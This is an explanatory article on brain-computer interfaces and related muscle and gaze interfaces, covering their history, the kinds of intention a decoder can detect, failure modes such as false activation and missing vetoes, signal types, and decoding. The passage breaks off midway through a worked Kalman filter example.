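# Controlling machines by thought and intention, and keeping them responsive to the operator

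## What it means to control a machine by intention

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device, such as a cursor, a robot arm, a wheelchair or a speech synthesiser. Related interfaces take their signal from the muscles or the eyes. The operator is the person whose intention the machine should carry out. Most operators today are people with paralysis who cannot use a keyboard or joystick, but an operator can also be a driver or a soldier.

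Much of the difficulty in building these machines lies in deciding when they should act. Signs of an intention often appear before the action itself, and they are uncertain. A machine that responds to them early feels quick, but it may finish before the operator can notice a mistake or change their mind. Waiting for stronger evidence reduces mistakes but may make the machine too slow to be worth using.

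### History and present state

Hans Berger discovered the brain's electrical activity in 1924, and Jacques Vidal coined the term "brain-computer interface" in the 1970s, according to a short history by Contrary Research, which writes for investors. In the 1960s Grey Walter used electroencephalography (EEG), which records that activity from the scalp, to let a person control a slide projector. Phillip Kennedy's first human implant followed in 1998. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* lists a 2006 trial in which a 25-year-old man with a spinal cord injury made a robot arm perform elementary movements with one degree of freedom. By 2012 a 58-year-old woman, fifteen years after a brainstem stroke, was using an implant in her motor cortex (the region that controls movement) to steer a robot arm to a target. She touched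 the target in 76% of attempts, grasped it in 47%, and drank coffee with the arm in four of six attempts.

In late 2026 most implants are still in trials. Infobae's *Implantes cerebrales en personas con parálisis siguieron captando señales* (2026) reports that implants in 14 participants in the long-running BrainGate trials kept recording from neurons for up to 7.3 years, although the decoding tests used on-screen cursor tasks and BrainGate's own team did the analysis. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, has had more than 30 participants and now has permission from the US regulator for a "pivotal" trial, a more advanced stage of testing, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). China's regulator has already approved an implant named NEO for sale, according to Qazinform's *China greenlights world's first invasive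 brain implant*. The device sits outside the brain tissue and drives an air-powered glove that closes the wearer's hand. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) describes a patient in Shanghai as the first person to receive a commercially approved implant. Headsets need no surgery, but the claims made for them go beyond the evidence. In July the company BrainCo demonstrated an EEG headset that it says can command humanoid robots, robot arms and robot dogs, but TechNode's *BrainCo demos thought-controlled robots at WAIC 2026* (2026) gives no error rates. Neuralink has also linked one participant's implant to Grok, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer, but has not published accuracy figures, according to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026).

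### The control loop

Suppose an operator cannot move her arms or legs. A cup of coffee and a cup of water are on the table in front of her, and a robot arm beside her can fetch either one. Real cases are only slightly more complicated. In 2024 a participant in the NEO trial, surnamed Dong, used a brain-controlled glove to grasp a cup and drink from it, according to People's Daily Online's *China approves world's first implantable brain-computer interface for medical use*.

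A woman with a spinal cord injury intends to drink a cup of coffee. The injury has cut the path from her brain to her muscles, but her motor cortex is still active, and electrodes can record that activity. *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing* (Thinnes-Elker, Iljina and colleagues, 2012) takes this as its basic case. (It suggests that after a stroke that destroys the motor cortex, electrodes might pick up more abstract signals from other regions, such as the prefrontal cortex.) A program called the decoder uses the recorded signal to estimate an intended movement, goal or word. That estimate becomes a command that moves a robotic arm. She watches the arm, and this feedback closes the loop by changing what she does next: she steers, relaxes, or tries to make it stop.

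How often the operator can correct the machine depends on the kind of command. A movement-level command sets the arm's velocity from moment to moment, so the operator can correct its path many times within one reach. A goal-level command, such as "fetch the coffee", leaves the path to the machine. *An Intention-Driven Semi-autonomous Intelligent Robotic System for Drinking* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that works this way. The user sends a single command through a non-invasive interface, and the robot locates the chosen object, grasps it and brings it to the user's mouth. This saves the user a great deal of effort, but one misread signal can set off the whole sequence.

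Every stage takes time, and the delay between an event in the brain or body and the machine's response to it is called latency. Designers generally want latency to be short, but a slower arm movement gives the operator more time to object. The review of implant trials reports that the average task in the 2012 robot-arm trial took 8.5 seconds, which is long enough for a person to see where the arm is heading.

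### Three meanings of "intent"

Thinnes-Elker and colleagues divide intent more finely than is usual in writing about these systems, which tends to treat it as a single thing that the brain either contains or does not. They borrow the division from the philosophers Michael Bratman and Elisabeth Pacherie, and it fits the example of the cups well.

A standing goal is a plan made in advance. In Bratman's example, someone decides in January to leave for Boston in April; our operator might decide at breakfast to have coffee at eleven. A decision to act now applies such a plan to the present situation, in which it is eleven, the cup is there and she wants it. Preparing the movement is more specific still, because it selects and sets up the motor programme for a reach to a particular spot at a particular speed. Later authors call these three distal, proximal and motor intentions. *What is new with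 Artificial Intelligence?* applies them to people who work with AI systems, where it matters which kind of intention the person and the machine can share.

A standing goal, a decision and the preparation of a movement can occur separately. A goal may last for months without producing any movement. Preparation can also begin without a decision, as in Pacherie's example of a smoker who finds that she is already reaching for the packet. Thinnes-Elker and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair user who may intend to turn right immediately, in a few seconds or on a day next week, and the chair has to respond differently in each case.

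It is harder to say whether the standing goal, the decision and the motor preparation overlap in time, but the answer affects what we can infer from a decoder's output. Detecting a standing goal would show that the operator was not yet acting if each stage ended when the next began, but not if all three ran together. Pacherie's later work favours a mixture, in which the standing goal comes first and the other two run at the same time.

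Brain imaging has not settled this question. Thinnes-Elker and colleagues pooled 22 imaging studies of intention in healthy people, which together reported 303 peaks of activity. Only two clusters recurred reliably, both in the supplementary motor area, a region involved in preparing movements. The team acknowledges that 22 studies may be too few. They also suspect, as other researchers have, that the studies used "intention" to refer to different mental states, which seems likely given how much the tasks differed.

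The best-known signal in this area is the readiness potential, a slow change in EEG that, on average, precedes a self-initiated movement. In the 1980s, Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported that this kind of brain activity began several hundred milliseconds before people became aware of intending to move, and researchers have argued about the finding ever since. *Being Present in Action* points out that people form some intentions long before they act, through deliberation and imagining the future, so a signal from the last moment before movement cannot capture everything they intend. A robot arm that starts on such a signal responds to preparation for movement, without separate evidence that the operator has decided to move.

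### What a decoder finds

Engineers train a decoder to recognise the brain activity that goes with particular actions, rather than to read thoughts in general. The operator attempts or imagines a set of actions while the system records, and the program learns which patterns go with which action. It then matches new activity against those patterns. Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6* describes a player who imagines tapping his ring finger to press the square button on a games controller, and imagines sliding his right hand forward to raise the nose of an aeroplane. The system responds to the imagined hand movement, so it works even if his brain activity contains nothing about aeroplanes.

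Thinnes-Elker and colleagues call such a mapping indirect. In a direct mapping, the signal and the result belong to the same function, as when an attempt to say "hello" produces the word "hello". Even then, the decoded content can be very narrow. In *Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales*, Salvaris and Haggard (2014) decoded whether twelve participants intended to move the left or the right hand, on a timescale of less than a second. Accuracy was above 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing between two equally likely hands. Because the participants acted on a cue, the experiment tested only which hand they meant to move, not whether they meant to move at all.

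Speech implants decode attempts to speak, though they can look like mind reading. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) describes a system with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which Casey Harrell used at home. Harrell has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and the system decoded words when he tried to speak. In News India Times' *She lost her voice*, the neurosurgeon Matthew Willsey explains that when a patient tries to make a "p", her motor cortex produces the pattern for that sound even if her lips cannot make it. Software then assembles such sounds into words and sentences.

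Even a narrow decoder can pick up thoughts that the user doesn't intend as commands. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, considers Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, who plays chess by imagining where the cursor should go. Suppose he pictures a pawn moving to d3 and then, a fraction of a second later, to d4. Considering a move and imagining it as a command draw on overlapping brain regions, and Mehta finds no known neural marker that separates them. The interface might therefore play a move he was only considering. Mehta also questions whether a stronger signal would identify the chosen move, because the vividness of imagery varies widely between people and no study has shown strength to be a reliable sign of commitment.

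The argument is conceptual, and Mehta reports no experiment in which a decoder made this mistake. Its likelihood must depend on how thoughts are mapped to commands. A player who triggers a button by imagining a ring-finger tap can think about aeroplanes without triggering it, because the two thoughts have little in common. The risk grows as designers make control more natural and let people imagine the result they want.

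### Four ways to fail

The most obvious failure is pursuing the wrong goal, as when the operator wants coffee and the arm brings water. The decoder may have matched a noisy signal to the wrong pattern, or she may have been comparing the two cups, as in Mehta's chess game. Dropping the cup is a different kind of error, one of handling. The woman in the 2012 trial touched her target far more often than she grasped it. When she touched it but failed to grasp it, the arm had reached the right object, and the failure was in handling it.

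A false activation is an action that the machine starts without a command from the operator. For example, the arm reaches for a cup while the operator is talking to a visitor. She is then in the idle state, in which she intends no command and the machine should do nothing. She may spend most of the day in this state, so an error rate that looks small in a short test can become intolerable at home. Her brain remains active while she is idle. Thinnes-Elker and colleagues describe a person with a bionic arm who feels the urge to scratch a mosquito bite but decides against it, and another who would like to punch a rude companion but has no intention of doing so. A decoder that responded to the urge alone would carry out both actions. The researchers do not conclude that machines should ignore every movement made without a conscious decision, because people rely on automatic actions when they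 have no time to deliberate, for instance while driving.

A machine can identify the right goal but act on it at the wrong time. Suppose the operator intends to drink her coffee once it has cooled, but the arm brings it now. The decoder has correctly identified her standing goal but treated it as a decision to act. A machine can also respond too late. Salvaris and Haggard point out that many interfaces based on imagined movement work only if the person sustains the intention for several seconds, much longer than people normally take to prepare an action.

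The last failure occurs when the machine fails to detect a change of mind. She chooses the coffee, the arm starts moving, and she remembers that the cup has been there since yesterday. Nothing was wrong with the original command, so a test that compared the arm's action with that command would record a success. She needs a veto, a way to cancel an action already prepared or begun, and this requires a separate signal. Thinnes-Elker and colleagues cite imaging studies that link deliberate restraint to the dorsal fronto-medial cortex and associate intending to act with other areas. An implant that records only from the motor cortex may have no direct access to the restraint signal.

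Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. If the decoder gathers more evidence before it commits, the arm will bring fewer wrong cups and start fewer uninvited reaches, but it will start later. If the arm starts early and moves fast, she has less time in which changing her mind can still affect what it does.

### What a button press adds

Suppose the operator could still move one finger, and used it to press a button for coffee. The press tells the machine which cup she wants and shows that she went through with the choice. She can picture the press, rest her finger on the button and decide against it, and the arm stays still. The press also sets the time of the command, and because she feels it, she knows she has given an order before the arm starts to move. As long as nobody touches the button, the machine can reasonably treat her as idle.

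In Mehta's account of action, an intention X leads directly to a visible effect Y in ordinary movement. With a BCI, the chain becomes X ⇒ M ⇒ Y, where M is the imagined movement that the interface decodes. A chess player who uses her hand can imagine as many moves as she likes without moving a piece. For a BCI user, imagining a movement is the input, so the separation between considering a move and making it depends on how well the decoder tells them apart.

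Pressing a button does not prove intention. People press the wrong one, and Pacherie's smoker could presumably press one out of habit. An operator who changes her mind a second after pressing also needs another control to stop the arm. But because the button is separate from the brain decoder, a decoder fault cannot produce a button press.

Users in Neuralink's speech trial needed a physical button to start and end the decoding, but a new prototype recognises from brain activity when the user wants to speak, Chip.pl reports. This is useful because ALS gradually takes away control of the muscles, so the people who most need the implant will eventually be unable to press a button. But the check that the user wants to speak and the command itself now come from the same recording, so one misleading pattern could both start the decoding and be decoded as speech. Neuralink has tried the feature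 with one participant and has published no detailed figures on its reliability.

Designers can restore some of the check after decoding. According to NIH, Harrell could rate each statement's accuracy and correct it by moving a cursor. This suits text, because a wrong word stays on the screen until someone fixes it. It helps less when the synthesiser has already spoken the word, or when a cup of hot coffee is already tilting towards the operator's mouth.

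## Choosing a signal: brain, muscle, eye and inner speech

An operator who cannot press a button has to use other signals, which usually give the machine only part of the information a press would. Her gaze shows which cup she is looking at, but she also looks at cups she does not want. An imagined hand movement can tell a robotic arm to start, but not which object to reach for. Some signals also require surgery, and others take several seconds of concentration for each command.

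### Electrodes in the cortex

Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an electrode in brain tissue can detect spikes from nearby cells. The NeuroPort array, which surgeons first implanted in a patient in 2004, has 96 such electrodes, according to the 2026 clinical review *Brain-computer interface*.

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, used arrays of 64 electrodes, each 1.5 mm long. They sampled the voltage 30,000 times a second and filtered out slow fluctuations. Every 10 or 20 milliseconds, software counted how often the voltage on each electrode had crossed a threshold and passed the counts to the decoder, along with a measure of the signal's power. In the motor cortex, a decoder can use such counts to identify the movement a person is attempting, in enough detail to steer a robot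 arm or distinguish spoken sounds. The counts suit movement-level commands because they update quickly.

The recordings are not stable, however. Average firing rates drift even when the person's intentions stay the same, so Kunz and colleagues subtracted each electrode's average separately for every block of trials. The electrodes can also move. In 2024 some of the threads in Noland Arbaugh's brain slipped out of the tissue and his control of the cursor deteriorated, according to *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* (2026). Neuralink restored his control by changing how the software processed the signals.

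The operator also has to undergo brain surgery. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (2023) covers 14 adults who received implants between 2004 and 2021. Over a combined 12,203 days, they had 68 device-related adverse events, about one for every 180 days of use. The term covers minor problems as well as serious ones. In the system Kunz and colleagues used, a cable connects the computer to a socket that passes through the skin, which limits when and where a person can use the implant.

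### Electrodes on the surface and in a vein

Electrodes can also lie on the surface of the brain, where they record the combined activity of many neurons instead of the spikes of a few. This technique, electrocorticography, leaves the tissue intact but still requires an operation through the skull. It captures less detail than electrodes in the cortex, but Martin, Iturrate and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding Inner Speech Using Electrocorticography*, considered recordings from inside the skull precise enough in space and time to be good candidates for decoding inner speech. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* (2026), describes a stroke patient who controlled a computer through surface electrodes implanted to help him recover movement. CorTec, which makes the implant, believes he is the first person to use one device for both purposes.

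The Stentrode, made by Synchron, is implanted without opening the skull. A surgeon inserts a mesh tube through the jugular vein in the neck and guides it into the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein that runs along the top of the brain beside the motor cortex. There the mesh expands against the vein wall. It carries 16 platinum electrodes, and a lead connects them to a unit under the skin below the collarbone, as *Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface* (2025) describes.

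Tests in sheep suggest that recording through the vein wall loses surprisingly little signal. According to the 2020 review *Over the Horizon*, an early study found the recordings similar to those from electrodes above the brain's outer membrane and slightly worse than those from electrodes beneath it. A later study found all three types of recording comparable after three weeks. The larger constraint is that surgeons can place the electrodes only where a suitable vein runs.

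In people, the Stentrode has so far yielded a small set of commands. The 2026 review *Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing* reports on a first trial with four severely paralysed patients, none of whom had a serious adverse event in the following year. The team could distinguish five to seven attempted limb movements in each patient, which is enough to choose between objects but not to guide a hand smoothly. The patients wrote emails and managed their money by combining the implant with an eye tracker. The heart's electrical activity also contaminates the recording, and *Preserving Motor Features by Alternative Re‐Referencing to Remove Heart Artifact* (2026) examines ways to remove this contamination without losing the movement signal.

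A less invasive implant can still fail mechanically. *Имплант для управления компьютером силой мысли не прошёл первые испытания* reports that Synchron has paused recruitment for the trial of its second-generation system because the device did not perform as expected in its first patients. The new system transmits by Bluetooth and has fewer electrodes. The company blames the connecting lead rather than the Stentrode itself, and says the fault did not endanger patients.

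### EEG: imagined movement, flicker and rare events

EEG electrodes sit on the scalp, separated from the neurons by the skull, so they detect activity only when large numbers of neurons change voltage together. Other sources of electricity in the head, particularly the eyes, interfere with the signal. Lew, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2012), in *Detection of self-paced reaching movement intention from EEG signals*, recorded from 64 electrodes but analysed only 34, because eye movements affected many of the others.

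*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) divides brain signals into those a person generates independently of outside events and those an outside event provokes. Imagined movement produces the first kind. When someone moves a hand or prepares to, rhythms between about 8 and 30 cycles per second weaken over the motor cortex on the opposite side of the head. Imagining the movement has a similar effect, so a decoder can estimate which hand the person is imagining moving. The designer decides what each hand means, such as left for water and right for coffee. The operator can start whenever she likes, but she usually needs training, and some people never produce a clear enough signal.

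The response to flicker requires less of her. Each target on a display flickers at its own rate. When she looks at one, her visual cortex responds at the same rate, producing a signal called the steady-state visual evoked potential. The computer identifies the target by finding the matching frequency in the EEG. Most brain-robot interfaces that use augmented reality, in which a headset adds graphics to the wearer's view of the room, rely on this signal, according to *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026).

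A third method uses the P300, a positive voltage change roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare event that matters to the person. In a typical speller, letters flash in turn while the user waits for the one she wants, and the flash that produces a P300 identifies it. This method suits our operator less well because, with only two cups, neither flash would be rare, so the designer would have to add other options.

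Flicker and P300 responses show what has caught the operator's attention, which is weaker evidence of her intention than a deliberate command. Blankertz and colleagues describe a P300 in drivers when the car in front braked suddenly. It showed that they recognized the brake light as important, but no driver produced it as a command. With these methods, the machine also controls when the operator can answer, because she cannot respond to a target until it flashes or flickers.

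### Muscles and the wristband

Electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles, usually with electrodes on the skin. A nerve cell in the spinal cord and the muscle fibres it controls form a motor unit. Each time the nerve cell fires, its fibres produce a small voltage, and the electrodes pick up the sum from many units. Because the muscle amplifies the nerve's signal, EMG stands out from the background noise far better than EEG does. EMG also detects intention at a later stage, when the command has reached the muscle and the person has gone further than considering a movement.

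Meta (2025) emphasises this difference in describing its wristband, which senses muscle activity, not brain signals. The company has an interest in reassuring customers that the device doesn't read their thoughts, but the physiology supports the distinction, because someone can think about pinching her fingers without producing the muscle activity of a pinch.

*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes Meta's wristband. The band has 48 electrode pins, which form 16 recording channels around the wrist, and it samples each channel 2,000 times a second. The hardest problem was variation between people. The same pinch produces different signals on different wrists, and even on one wrist after the wearer takes the band off and puts it back on. A decoder trained on one person usually worked badly on another. The team overcame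 this by training general decoders on data from between 162 and 6,627 people, depending on the task.

The gesture decoder recognises nine events, including thumb swipes, a thumb tap, and the start and end of finger pinches. Twenty-four people who had never used such a decoder for the task tried it in a closed-loop test, in which users see what the machine does and can respond. It detected the expected action between 89% and 95% of the time, depending on the gesture. Some errors came from people making the wrong gesture, since similar confusions appeared when others used a games controller for the task. Users completed 0.88 gestures per second with the decoder, compared with 1.45 on the controller. All 24 finished the task, although a supervisor coached some who struggled.

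The band also let people write by moving their fingers as if they held a pen. Kaifosh and Reardon put the rate at 528 bits per minute, compared with 100–300 for EEG spellers. The wristband was faster partly because its users could move their hands. The team trained its general decoders on able-bodied people, and says it is unclear whether the decoders will work for patients.

Other groups have built EMG devices for people with damaged nerves or brains, who often retain some muscle activity even when the hand hardly moves. *MyoGestic* (2025) describes a 32-channel bracelet for people with neural lesions. The wearer tries to copy the movement of a hand on a screen, while a second on-screen hand shows the movement the decoder has detected. Meyers, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding hand and wrist movement intention from chronic stroke survivors with hemiparesis*, used a forearm sleeve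 with 150 electrodes. Someone with no usable arm muscles can use other parts of the body. Lu and Zhou (2019), in *Hands-Free Human-Computer Interface Based on Facial Myoelectric Pattern Recognition*, used five facial movements to move and click a cursor. Ten people typed and drew using four sensors, but all were able-bodied.

Brain activity precedes muscle activity, but the usable lead is shorter than the measured one. Lew and colleagues asked eight healthy people to reach for a target whenever they wished. On average, an EEG decoder using the readiness potential first did better than chance 460 milliseconds before the hand left its starting button, and the biceps became active 263 milliseconds before, which suggests a lead of about 200 milliseconds for the brain signal. But the decoder performed best about 167 milliseconds before the movement, when the biceps was already active, and even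 then it detected only 76% of reaches on average. The team also scored recorded data with a filter that used samples from both before and after each moment. A live machine would not have the later samples, so it could not count on the full lead.

### Gaze

An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate where a person is looking. It is the most direct way to point at an object without hands, and many people can still use one after losing almost every other movement. *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode* (2025) describes two men with advanced ALS who could still use an eye tracker, although they depended on ventilators and could not speak or move their limbs.

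Gaze can identify a cup before the operator has decided to drink from it, but this early information is hard to use because she may only be looking to check whether the coffee is still steaming. Designers usually make the machine wait until she has looked at an object for a set time, called the dwell time. A short dwell time causes unwanted selections, and a long one forces her to stare. Zhang and colleagues settled on three seconds, which they found comfortable. Almost all of the delay comes from this wait, since their headset measured gaze 72 times a second.

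### Attempted and inner speech

Speech implants can decode both attempted speech and inner speech, in which a person says the words in her head without trying to move. Inner speech is attractive because attempted speech is tiring and depends on breathing, which slows it down. Kunz and colleagues tested three participants with whole sentences. They preferred inner speech, although the decoder made considerably more mistakes with it for two of them.

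Attempted and inner speech are closely related in the motor cortex. Kunz and colleagues asked four people, three with ALS and one who had had a brainstem stroke, to attempt to say, imagine, hear and silently read seven short words. In three participants, a decoder using recordings from the lower part of the motor cortex identified the word more often than chance (14.3%) in all of these conditions. It identified one woman's attempted words with 97.9% accuracy and her imagined words with 72.6%. In another woman, the decoder was more accurate for words she only heard (92.1%) than for words she attempted to say (80.0%).

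The team then considered why inner speech does not move the mouth. One possibility was that the brain represents inner and attempted speech in separate patterns of activity, so that one can vary without affecting the other. Another was that the patterns are the same but too weak during inner speech to trigger movement. The team represented each word as a list of firing rates across the electrodes and measured how strongly the lists for the same word correlated between inner and attempted speech. The correlations were mostly high, and the differences between words were smaller in inner speech. This favours the second explanation, although the brain might also block the movement at a later stage.

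They also found that average activity differed between attempted and imagined speech, regardless of the word. They mixed attempted and imagined words at random so that slow drift in the recordings could not explain the difference. They called the line from the centre of the attempted-word patterns to the centre of the imagined-word patterns the "motor-intent" dimension. When they removed this dimension from the data, a decoder still recognised the words but more often confused attempted speech with inner speech.

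A decoder can therefore learn to tell attempted speech from inner speech, but it will not necessarily do so without specific training. When Kunz and colleagues trained decoders only on attempted speech, the decoders also recognised inner speech better than chance. The usual training data contains no examples of inner speech that the decoder should ignore, so it may treat a private thought as a faint attempt to speak.

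People produce some of this speech without being told to. One woman memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in the same directions. Before she moved, the recordings contained information about all three arrows, probably because she was repeating something like "up, right, up" to herself. The team detected no such information when she memorised a single arrow, which she had no need to rehearse, or a sequence of lines that she could remember as a picture. In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes, and the decoder produced rising numbers as they counted. It could not decode free thought, and most of its output was gibberish when the team asked people to think about a favourite film quote or food.

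These results challenge *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses* (2023), which considered it likely that imagined speech largely bypasses the speech-motor areas. That would have given users some natural protection against unintended decoding. Kunz and colleagues also found that inner speech produced weaker signals than attempted speech, but that these were often strong enough to decode. Their four participants are too few to show how common decodable inner speech is, and several of the regions they sampled carried no usable signal.

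The motor-intent dimension separates trying to speak from imagining speech, which limits its use for Mehta's chess problem. If inner speech controls the machine, a command and a passing thought are both imagined, so this dimension can't be expected to separate them. Such a system needs another safeguard, such as a keyword the user says in her head to switch it on.

### Combining gaze with imagined movement

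Biological signals are noisy, and they vary between people and within the same person over time. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends combining complementary sources and calibrating for each user. Sources can be combined as evidence for the same decision. In a driving simulator study that Blankertz and colleagues review, researchers estimated that adding EEG and leg EMG to pedal measurements could allow the system to detect emergency braking about 130 milliseconds sooner. The operator can also use one source to select an object and another to select the action.

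Zhang and colleagues took the second approach. Their participants wore an augmented-reality headset over an EEG cap and sat beside a robot arm. To drink, a participant looked at the mug for three seconds. The words "Place" and "Use" then appeared on either side of it. He imagined pushing with his left arm to choose "Place" or pulling with his right hand to choose "Use". The system accepted an answer once the decoder had given the same result three times in a row. The chosen command appeared as text that filled up over five seconds, and then the robot carried out the movement by itself.

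Looking away before the decoder had chosen an action cancelled the selection of the object. After that, it switched the command to the other action, so a participant who looked away from "Use" would make the robot place the mug in the rack. This is a quick way to correct a decoder with only two options, but it does not help someone who has decided against both.

Eighteen healthy adults used the system to drink from a mug, put a spoon in a drawer and put a plate in an oven. The robot completed every step at the first attempt except placing the mug, which failed for two people, who had to repeat the command. The brain signal was much less reliable. On recorded data, the EEG decoder chose correctly between the two actions 70% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Individual results ranged from 60% to 94%. Accuracy rose to 86% in live use, but that figure measures the whole interface,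 not EEG alone, because it includes the requirement for three matching results and the corrections that people made by looking away.

The interface was also slow. The drinking task took 112 seconds on average, although the robot's two movements took only about 39 of them. Each command needed at least eight seconds for the gaze selection and confirmation text, plus the time to decode the imagined movement.

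This feasibility study shows that the system can work. It does not show that the system would help people with paralysis, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, since none of the participants was paralysed and about half considered themselves experienced with BCIs. Participants also followed set tasks in a single session, so the results do not show how often the arm would start when the user did not intend it to during an afternoon at home, or whether people would still want to wear both a cap and a headset after a month. Some found the combination uncomfortable within the session. The study would probably also have missed rare faults, such as one that occurs once in 500 actions, because the robot carried out only 146 actions in total.

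The study also does not establish that EEG was worth adding. Zhang and colleagues point out that users could have given every command with their eyes. They divided the commands among several kinds of input because earlier research had found that doing so improves performance and reduces effort, but they did not test a version that used gaze alone.

### The signals compared

The delays in this table are not directly comparable, because some are delays in the recording equipment and others include the time a person needs to give a command.

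| Signal | Invasiveness | Signal delay | Typical number of commands | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the cortex | Brain surgery; electrodes enter the tissue | Counts every 10–20 ms, before decoding (Kunz and colleagues, 2025) | From 7 single words to sentences from a 125,000-word vocabulary (Kunz and colleagues, 2025) | Drifting signals; inner speech that resembles attempted speech |
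| Electrodes on the surface | Surgery through the skull; tissue stays intact | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Activity of many neurons mixed together |
| Electrodes in a vein | Catheter through the neck; unit in the chest | A sample every 0.5 ms, before decoding (*Signal properties and stability of a chronically implanted endovascular brain computer interface*, 2025) | 5–7 attempted movements (*Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing*, 2026) | Few possible positions; heartbeat |
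| EEG, imagined movement | None; cap | 4 s of imagining per calibration trial (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) | 2 (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) | Weak signal; large differences between people |
| EEG, flicker or rare event | None; cap and display | About 300 ms for the P300, before any repetition | One per target on the display | Attention without a wish to act |
| EMG at the wrist | None; wristband | About 1.1 s per completed gesture (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) | 9 gesture events (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) | Position of the band; differences between people |
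| Gaze | None; camera or headset | 3 s dwell time (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) | One per object in view | Looking without choosing |

### A signal for the two cups

Our operator can talk, so on most days she could ask the robot for coffee. She needs another method when she is talking to a visitor or the room is noisy. The best choice then is for her to select the cup with her gaze and make a deliberate facial movement, recorded by EMG, to tell the arm to fetch it.

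Gaze suits the first part because the cups are in front of her and she can look at the one she wants without training. The facial movement adds a separate act that she can withhold while she looks, which gaze alone doesn't provide. A spinal cord injury normally spares the facial muscles because their nerves come directly from the brain. Muscle signals are also likely to be more dependable than imagined movement. Meta's wristband usually picked the right gesture from several, whereas the EEG decoder in the augmented-reality study often chose wrongly between two actions. The wristband results come from healthy hands, so they are only a rough guide to how well facial signals would work for her.

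The facial movement should be chosen carefully, because people move their faces all the time. A firm jaw clench is rare in conversation, but the operator might make one while chewing a biscuit and looking at a cup of coffee, which could trigger an unintended command. Lu and Zhou tested facial EMG without gaze selection, and Zhang and colleagues paired gaze with EEG, so pairing gaze with facial EMG would need its own trial, preferably one that includes eating.

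An implant would make more sense if she wanted to guide the arm herself from moment to moment, or if she had ALS and expected to lose control of her face. To choose between two cups, she can already use her eyes and jaw, without the risks of surgery.

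## Turning the signal into a command

Suppose our operator decides to have the surgery after all, because she wants to steer the arm herself. The electrodes in her motor cortex now record a continuous stream of voltages, and the decoder has to turn it into a velocity for the arm many times a second.

### From voltage to movement

The first step is filtering, which removes the parts of the recording that carry no useful information. In EEG these include interference from mains wiring, at 50 or 60 cycles per second, and slow shifts caused by sweat or a slipping electrode. When the electrodes are in the cortex, the software keeps only the fast changes, because spikes are brief.

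Feature extraction reduces the remaining signal to a few numbers that change with the person's intention. For electrodes in the cortex, these are usually counts of how often the voltage crosses a threshold. For imagined movement in EEG, the feature is the strength of a rhythm, which takes longer to measure. Measuring a rhythm of 10 cycles per second over five cycles takes half a second, however fast the computer is.

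Calibration then teaches the decoder what the features mean for this particular person. A cursor moves to a series of targets by itself while the operator tries to move her hand along with it. The software looks for a relationship between the features at each moment and the velocity of the cursor. A second round often follows, in which she controls the cursor herself with the rough decoder from the first. The software assumes that she was aiming straight at the target throughout, even when the cursor went elsewhere. BrainGate's *publications timeline* lists a 2018 study that got from calibration to cursor control in under four minutes.

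Calibrating a speech implant requires known sentences instead of known targets. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Neuralink calibrated its system for Kenneth Shock, who has ALS. He voiced set sentences, then mouthed them silently, and finally said them in his head without moving.

In all these procedures, the "known" intention is the instruction the researchers gave the operator. They assume that she followed it and do not measure what she intends.

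After calibration, the decoder can estimate the operator's intention without instructions that specify it. The estimate may be a choice from a fixed list, such as "left hand" or "right hand", or a quantity such as velocity. The last step converts this estimate into a command for the device. For example, a cursor program multiplies the velocity by the time since the last update and moves the pointer by that distance. Designers often add a speed limit or smoothing at this step, but smoothing adds delay.

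### The Kalman filter

For a long time the standard way to estimate cursor velocity was the Kalman filter, which engineers also use to track aircraft and satellites. It combines the previous velocity estimate with the latest neural activity, because each is unreliable alone. The filter first predicts that the velocity will be close to what it was a moment ago, since hands do not normally change speed at random. It then corrects that prediction using the neural activity. It repeats these two steps, updating a measure of the estimate's uncertainty at each one.

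Take a cursor that moves only left and right, and a single electrode. During calibration, the electrode counted 20 spikes a second when the operator was at rest and 2 more for every centimetre per second of intended speed to the right. The filter's last estimate was 4 cm/s, with a variance of 2. (Variance measures uncertainty, so a larger number means a less certain estimate.)

In the predict step, the filter keeps its velocity estimate at 4 cm/s. She may have changed the velocity slightly, so the filter adds 1 to the variance, which becomes 3.

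In the correct step, it looks at the electrode, which now shows 40 spikes a second. That is 20 above rest, so the neural activity on its own implies 10 cm/s. But one electrode is noisy, and calibration has shown that such readings have a variance of 6. The filter decides how far to trust the reading by calculating a number called the gain:

gain = predicted variance / (predicted variance + reading variance) = 3 / (3 + 6) = 1/3

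It then moves a third of the way from the prediction to the reading:

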